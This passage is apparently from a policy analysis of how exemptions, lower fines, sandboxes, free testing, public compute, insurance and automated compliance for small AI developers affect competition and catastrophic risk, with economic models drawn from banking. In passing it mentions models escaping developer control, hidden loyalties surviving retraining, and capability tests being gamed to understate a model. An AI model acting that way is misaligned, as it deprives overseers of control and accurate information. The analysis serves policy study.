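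Many of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose would cost laboratories money. Laboratories would have to tell officials, legislators and independent auditors what their internal models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. SB 53 exempts developers with little revenue from its reports on internal use, so it removes some of the oversight needed to address this danger. Davidson and colleagues also want laboratories to share access to powerful models with several independent groups, which could limit a leader's advantage sooner than waiting for a competitor to catch up.

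They recommend against merging AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary, though they accept that a merger could ease the race and make model weights harder to steal. Their argument supports keeping several well-supervised projects at the frontier, not having as many developers as possible.

### Why entry is hard at the frontier

Vipra and Korinek explain why a law that lowers compliance costs can do little to create frontier AI projects. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. A $1 billion model costs $10 per user if 100 million people use it and $1,000 per user if a million do. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and answer customers' questions, so a company that sells to many industries can spread the training cost further.

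Early entrants gain other advantages from exclusive contracts for computing power and from the data they collect from users. Newcomers often have to hire people away from the leaders, and usually have to pay them more to join a company that is behind. Leading laboratories have also stopped publishing important details of their models. A single producer would in principle be cheapest, since every further training run duplicates work, but it could then overcharge its customers.

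Behind the frontier, older chips are cheaper and easier to get, more engineers know the methods, and smaller models need fewer chips and engineers. Vipra and Korinek therefore predicted a few leaders, with intense competition among the developers behind them. The many open-weight models in 2026 fit that prediction, although the best of them have come closer to the leading models than the paper's description of 2023 would suggest.

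They see safety risks in both competition and monopoly. Competition may lead laboratories to cut corners, as in the race models, but a monopolist's profits could pay for faster development. If ten competitors each earn $1 billion a year, none can fund a $10 billion training run from one year's profit, whereas a single company earning $20 billion can. That company may also have enough buying power to corner the supply of chips and researchers.

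The second danger looks less important than it did in 2023, because investors now pay for enormous data centers long before those centers make a profit. A monopolist would also have less reason to hurry, since no rival could take its customers. It might still hurry if its leaders wanted powerful AI for its own sake.

Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to entry and hold the leading companies to strict safety standards, much as they regulate electricity suppliers. To keep the market open, competition authorities would examine mergers and exclusive contracts for computing power, block contracts that keep researchers from joining rivals, and break up companies as a last resort. The standards could include safety audits, disclosure and perhaps a license to operate.

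They recognize that compliance costs burden small companies more. When discussing rules for AI products in particular industries, they accept that strict requirements may increase concentration and leave competition authorities to correct it. That approach lowers the barriers that matter most at the frontier while keeping the safety rules in place. A revenue exemption frees a well-funded startup from safety duties without helping it get chips or researchers.

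### What happened when banks faced more competition

Economists have studied a similar question in banking for decades. A failing bank can harm people who never dealt with it, and deposit insurance spares its owners some of the losses from a bad gamble. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that American banks had been careful partly because limits on competition made a banking license valuable, and a bank that failed would lose that value.

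Suppose a gamble has a 5 percent chance of ruining a bank whose future profits are worth $1 billion. Its owners will take the gamble only if they expect to gain more than $50 million from it. If new competitors reduce the value of those profits to $200 million, that threshold falls to $10 million. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer.

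*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) describes an effect in the other direction. Banks with little competition charge higher interest, which gives borrowers a reason to choose riskier projects, so competition can make loans safer. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a dominant laboratory whose high prices drove customers to free models with weaker safeguards.

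*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) combines two effects of competition between banks. Competition lowers interest rates, so fewer borrowers default, but banks also earn less from good loans to cover their losses on bad ones. In the model, adding a few competitors to a concentrated market can make it safer, but adding more beyond that makes it riskier.

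Evidence from actual banks is also mixed. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the market, but more likely where rules restricted competition. These results are compatible, because a market can have a few large companies and still be open to newcomers. They fit Vipra and Korinek's advice to keep entry possible without aiming for any particular number of companies.

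The closest parallel to compliance relief comes from nineteenth-century American banking. A new national bank needed twice as much starting capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a slightly smaller one. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used this difference to compare markets with easier and harder entry. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy did better, but banks also took more risk and failed more often.

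That is good evidence that cheaper entry can make established companies less careful. It applies best to AI if developers fear losing a profitable business and the cost in question keeps newcomers out. The capital requirement did keep them out, but a safety report is a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model. Most towns could recover from a bank failure, so the extra growth may have been worth the risk, but nobody could say the same of a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

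Drawing on bank regulation, Vipra and Korinek also suggest that regulators could require leading AI companies to spend on safety research in proportion to the risks of their models. Banks must similarly hold capital in proportion to their risks, and the most important banks face extra scrutiny. But a bank that is too important to close may expect a rescue and take more risks. In the same way, a government whose hospitals and army all ran on one company's AI might hesitate to switch it off, even if it became very dangerous.

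### Which newcomers would help

A newcomer reduces the danger of dependence only if it keeps working when the leader fails, and it has to do so without creating an equal danger of its own. Let f be the yearly chance that a failure at the leader would cause a catastrophe, w the chance that the newcomer would prevent it, and p the chance that the newcomer causes a separate one. The newcomer lowers the total risk, roughly, if

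f × w > p

If f is 0.5 percent and w is 40 percent, the newcomer removes 0.2 percentage points of risk. That outweighs the risk it adds if p is 0.1 percent, but not if p is 0.3 percent. If it shares the leader's base model and cloud provider, w might be only 10 percent, which would cut the benefit to 0.05 points. These figures are invented, but the newcomer's net effect depends on both its independence and its care. A duty to test and secure its models lowers p without reducing w, unless the cost keeps the company from entering.

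A frontier startup with its own base model has the best chance of checking a leading developer that abuses its power, if it stays close in capability. It could also audit other laboratories' systems and take over some of their customers. But it can do great harm itself, and compliance costs seldom decide whether it enters the market. Access to computing power would do far more to help such a company enter than a lighter safety law would.

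*Open-weight followers* are more useful as a backup against faults and withdrawn access, a role in which independence and reliability matter more than being at the frontier. Lowering American compliance costs would add few of them at present, since the leading ones are Chinese and many fall below the compute thresholds. A lower threshold could bring American followers with small budgets under the rules, and free testing would then help keep their models available as a backup.

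*Modifiers* add some variety when they retrain a model thoroughly on their own data, but the retrained model may keep a fault or hidden loyalty from the original. *Product builders* add almost none if they all rent the same model. They can still reduce their dependence on any one provider by designing their products to work with several, which requires interoperability more than relief from frontier safety duties.

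## Ways of lowering costs and their effects on risk

Governments can exempt a small developer from a safety requirement, reduce the penalty for violating it, or help the developer meet it. All three can save the developer money. Their effect on risk depends on what safety work the developer would have done otherwise and on how it spends the savings.

### Excusing small developers

A *full exemption* costs the government nothing and leaves the developer with nothing to file, but the public bears any added risk. SB 53 in effect exempts every company whose models all stay below its compute threshold, which is harmless only as long as those models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

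*Lighter duties by size* keep part of the law in force, and their effect on risk depends largely on which part. If documents account for $300,000 of a $1 million compliance bill, as in the earlier example, a legislature could cut the paperwork by two-thirds and save the developer $200,000 without removing any tests. The three state laws come closer to doing the reverse, because they excuse small frontier developers from safety frameworks but keep the release report and the more useful duty to report serious incidents.

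*Lower fines* change only what a company risks by breaking the law, so a company that already complies would worry less but save no money. The AI Act limits the fine for a small company with €5 million in revenue to €150,000, or 3% of revenue. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the expected fine is at most €30,000, which is less than many serious tests would cost. Under a frontier safety law that copied this limit, officials could not fine a startup that had raised $1 billion but had no revenue. American workplace inspections prevented injuries only when they led to penalties, which is another reason for caution about lowering fines. A safer design would lower the fines for late or incomplete paperwork and keep them high for concealing a danger.

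### Sandboxes, templates and standards

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the AI Act requires EU countries to provide them, normally free for small companies, so taxpayers bear most of the cost. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone it harms. It also learns what the law requires before spending much on the product, which might have helped PerceptIn, the self-driving startup that needed 400 days to answer one city's questions. Sandboxes should lower risk slightly for product builders. They suit frontier models less well, because a model that escapes its developer's control can do harm during the trial, and nobody can test an open-weight release on a small scale.

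*Templates* save a company from working out what a document must contain. The European Commission has one for the summary of training data that developers of general-purpose models must publish. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) explains that a company building on such a model normally relies on the developer's summary and documents only what it controls, such as the data it used for further training. Without this division of duties, small companies would have to provide information about data they never had.

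Shared standards specify how much testing is enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that follows official guidance will only have to fix a failure going forward. In practice, this turns a strict duty into something like a duty of due diligence. Small companies gain legal certainty at little public expense, but if the standard omits a danger, all the developers who follow it may fail to test for it.

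### Free and subsidized testing

Under *free or subsidized testing*, a public body runs safety tests or pays someone else to run them. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already test models at public expense, though they choose models based on capabilities rather than the developer's financial need.

Giving a startup $700,000 of free tests adds safety work only if the startup would not have paid for those tests itself. Otherwise, it leaves the startup with $700,000 to spend on a more capable model. Public funding for tests therefore improves safety most at developers that have dangerous models and no plans to test them. Those developers may also be the least likely to volunteer, so free testing should work better alongside a legal duty to test than as a substitute for one.

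Testing 20 developers a year at $700,000 each would cost $14 million, more than the $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The $14 million is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but recruiting experts may be harder than finding the money. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 report that only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government.

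Companies could also pay through fees. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, of which $2.4 billion came from fees on companies. If fees for AI testing rose with revenue, large laboratories would pay for testing small ones. *Certified Safe* warns that fees risk regulatory capture, since the agency comes to depend on the industry's money. It also suggests that a regulator could obtain automated tests from the developers it trusts most. That would save work, but a leading laboratory would then write the tests used on its smaller competitors.

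A free test can also give false assurance. Suppose the public test misses 10 percent of dangerous models, and a careful developer's own tests miss 5 percent. If the developer keeps running its own tests and the errors are independent, the two together miss 0.5 percent. If it drops its own tests because the public one is free, the share missed rises from 5 to 10 percent. For a careless developer whose own tests miss 40 percent, the same switch lowers the share missed to 10 percent.

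### Public computing power

It matters what a government makes cheaper, because a test can do little except reveal something about a model, while chips can be used either to run safety tests or to train a more capable model. In the race model that includes prices, a small discount on computing power usually reduces safety unless the conflict between safety and performance is weak.

SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan *CalCompute*, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing spends 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year on computing subsidies for companies that work with large AI models, and that Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu have similar programs. Beijing's budget would pay for roughly one training run of 10^25 operations on chips rented at $2 an hour, or for 14,000 modifications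 at $1,000 each. Subsidies of this size can help many developers who modify existing models but are too small to create a frontier laboratory.

Qian and colleagues analyze a market in which two competing companies adapt one provider's AI model. They find that computing subsidies leave consumers better off only when computing power and data preparation are already fairly cheap, so subsidies that don't help consumers today may help them as chips improve. They measure what consumers gain from the products but don't include safety, so a subsidy could benefit consumers by their measure and still add to catastrophic risk.

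A government could reserve its chips for safety work, but a startup that received free chips for testing could switch its own chips from testing to training. The restriction works better for university groups that build no commercial models, such as researchers who study how to filter dangerous material out of training data. The government can also require testing and good security in return for access to a public cluster.

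### Mandatory insurance

Compulsory insurance raises a small developer's costs unless it replaces a more expensive duty. But an insurer with money at stake has a reason to inspect its customers, which partly makes up for the weak incentive companies have to prevent harm they couldn't pay for.

Trout contrasts two ways of requiring insurance. The first applies to many developers and product builders, with policies of around $100 million that may exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for this business and exclude the worst risks, and the largest AI companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers the second, which applies only to the few developers at the frontier, requires at least $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophic risks and bans self-insurance.

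Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that yearly premiums will be 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. A $100 million policy would cost $6 million to $10 million a year, which is up to a tenth of the funds of a startup that had raised $100 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less coverage if they do less business. That makes sense for harm caused by customers, but not for loss of control during training.

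Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write policies much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants the leading laboratories to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, under the threat that the government will force insurance companies to share the risk if the laboratories don't. Members of a mutual lose money when another member is careless, so they have reason to watch one another and pay for safety research together. Nuclear power offers a precedent for close supervision by insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, employs engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

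Trout finds that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even when the odds are uncertain, but the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. A mutual insurer could also become a private form of regulatory capture. If the leading laboratories owned the only insurer and the law required a policy, they could decide what a new rival paid and perhaps whether it could operate. Trout's employer, an AI insurer, could gain from mandatory insurance, though it did not fund the research.

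### Automated compliance

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) starts from the idea that AI may lower compliance costs even if governments do nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier are legal scholars who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, which would reduce the tradeoff between safety and innovation. Small companies have the most to gain. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a podcast interview about the paper, Frazier says that updating a privacy policy can cost $5,000 in legal fees for a startup that usually spends about $55,000 a month.

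AI systems could do some of the technical work of compliance, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running safety tests, watching for security incidents and helping explain how a model reaches its decisions. They could also do office work, such as following changes in the law, filing reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators. But AI software cannot guard a data center, replace human testers where a law specifically requires them, or shorten a six-month waiting period.

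A legislature that expects compliance costs to fall could save companies money by waiting to regulate, but the danger may arrive before the rule does. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an *automatability trigger*, a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting certain model weights without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that could, compared with internet access alone, make a person without advanced biological training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so.

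As with any duty based on capability, a developer must test its model to learn whether this law applies, and such tests now rely heavily on human experts. A large company can manage that, but the cost may be prohibitive for a small one. Under the trigger, the law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that

- wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones,
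- costs at most $10,000 per model and is available to every covered company on fair terms, and
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

All the figures are illustrative. The paper allows for a subsidy to help small laboratories pay for the test. Unlike compute and revenue thresholds, which determine who pays, the trigger aims to limit how much anyone pays. The trigger would also give software companies a reason to build the tools, because they would know a market was coming. Governments could speed this up by supplying data, subsidizing computing power for the toolmakers, or promising to buy the finished tools.

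O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved tools properly. Regulators might inspect them less often, or presume they had complied unless someone showed otherwise. Companies that gave the tool false information would lose this protection. The paper recommends several competing suppliers, because a single supplier could overcharge small customers.

Early results from automating paperwork and routine checks are encouraging. Paul and Nandy turned the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk products into 43 automatic checks and tried them on two business systems. The checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, including three violations serious enough for a penalty, with about 75 percent less labor. They can also run continuously, so they could catch changes that a one-time audit would miss, for example if a chatbot's rate of invented answers rose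 from 4 to 9 percent after a company updated the documents it consults. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents on nine systems. One agent looks for gaps in compliance and the other ranks ways to fix them, with people still involved.

Neither test dealt with catastrophic risk, where compliance is harder to automate. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes how software greatly reduced the work of earning ordinary security certificates by collecting settings from a company's cloud accounts. But a model's risk also depends on how it behaves, which nobody can determine from those settings.

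O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several weaknesses in the trigger. Dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools do, in which case the law would take effect too late. Officials may struggle to measure how much a tool saves. Someone could also use an automatic test for pathogen design as a training signal to build a model that is good at designing pathogens.

The accuracy requirement may be impossible to verify. To be 95 percent sure that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, officials would need to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch them all. If only a handful of such models exist, the law might never take effect. Officials could create variants of those few, but a test that catches 300 similar models may still miss a dangerous model that is unlike them.

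The example also limits the $10,000 cost of finding out whether the law applies, rather than the cost of obeying it. A startup whose business depends on publishing its weights could lose far more than that if the law applies.

Another objection is that companies will learn to satisfy the software instead of making their models safe. When Rozenshtein raised this in the interview, Frazier replied that a company would have little reason to change its behavior, because the tool would do work the company already had to do and would bring it no reward. This reply is hard to reconcile with the paper's proposal to reward users of approved tools. Frazier also overlooks that if a test decides whether a law applies, every developer has a reason to make its model look less capable than it is.

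### Where in the supply chain a duty should fall

Many small companies adapt or resell someone else's model, so a legislature can also lower their costs by placing the duty on the company that supplies it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this choice. In the simplest version of their model, a provider raises a model's safety to a level s, and a specialist then raises it to S. Their profits are

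provider: δrS − c₀s²

specialist: (1 − δ)rS − c₁(S − s)²

where r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, δ the provider's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ the two companies' costs of safety work. Either company can refuse to take part if it would lose money. If they share revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, the model gives these results:

| Minimum safety the law requires | Provider's level (s) | Final safety (S) | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
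|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist makes the product slightly less safe than having no rule. The provider knows that the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.49 to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. A strict rule for the specialist raises safety, but it leaves the specialist, which is the smaller company, with no profit, and any further cost would drive it out of the market. When both companies have safety duties, the product is twice as safe as it would be without a rule, and both earn more because each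 can rely on the other to do its part.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with cost curves of this shape, some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever the two companies share revenue. Such rules can also backfire in their simulations, where companies choose performance as well as safety. In the example, regulating the provider while exempting the specialist still makes the product safer than having no rule, which supports the state laws' focus on developers rather than product builders.

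Supporting the specialist also works well. If free testing halves the specialist's cost of safety work, final safety rises from 0.50 to 0.75 without any rule. A required minimum of 0.49 then no longer backfires, although one just below 0.75 would.

The model's main limitation is its assumption that customers pay more for safety, which is more realistic for a medical chatbot than for protection against a catastrophe. It also leaves out new entrants and assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly. Expert opinion is consistent with the model's result, however. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. The specialists placed the most responsibility for AI risks on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

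### The instruments and the four kinds of developer

The table shows the estimated effect of each instrument if a safety law otherwise applied in full to all four kinds of developer. The three signs in each cell stand for entry, care and oversight, in that order. Oversight means how much information officials can get about a developer and act on. A plus means more, a minus means less, a zero means little change, and a question mark means the effect could go either way. A dagger (†) marks an estimate with some evidence behind it, while the rest are based on reasoning alone.

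| Instrument | Frontier startup | Open-weight follower | Modifier | Product builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | 0 / − / − | + / − / − | + / − / − | +† / ? / − |
| Lighter duties by size | 0 / ? / − | + / ? / − | + / ? / − | +† / ? / − |
| Lower fines | 0 / −† / 0 | 0 / −† / 0 | + / −† / 0 | +† / −† / 0 |
| Regulatory sandbox | 0 / 0 / + | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | +† / + / + |
| Templates and standards | 0 / ? / + | + / ? / + | + / ? / + | +† / ? / + |
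| Free testing | 0 / + / + | + / + / +† | + / + / + | +† / + / + |
| Public computing power | 0 / ? / 0 | + / ? / 0 | + / ? / 0 | + / 0 / 0 |
| Insurance for frontier developers only | − / +† / + | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Automated compliance | 0 / ? / + | + / ? / + | + / ? / + | +† / ? / + |

Most of this evidence comes from other industries. The evidence on product builders' entry comes from apps that developers never launched after Europe's privacy law, the evidence on lower fines from workplace inspections, and the evidence on insurance from nuclear power. Only the evidence on free testing of open-weight followers comes from AI itself. Officials have learned from government tests what these models can do, but only after the models were released.

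Developers who modify existing models are the hardest to reach, because someone who works anonymously on downloaded weights will not apply for a free test. A $10,000 test also costs ten times as much as a $1,000 modification. The websites that host models could test them instead. Testing all 441,895 text-generating models on Hugging Face would cost about $4.4 billion at $10,000 each, or $4.4 million at $10 each.
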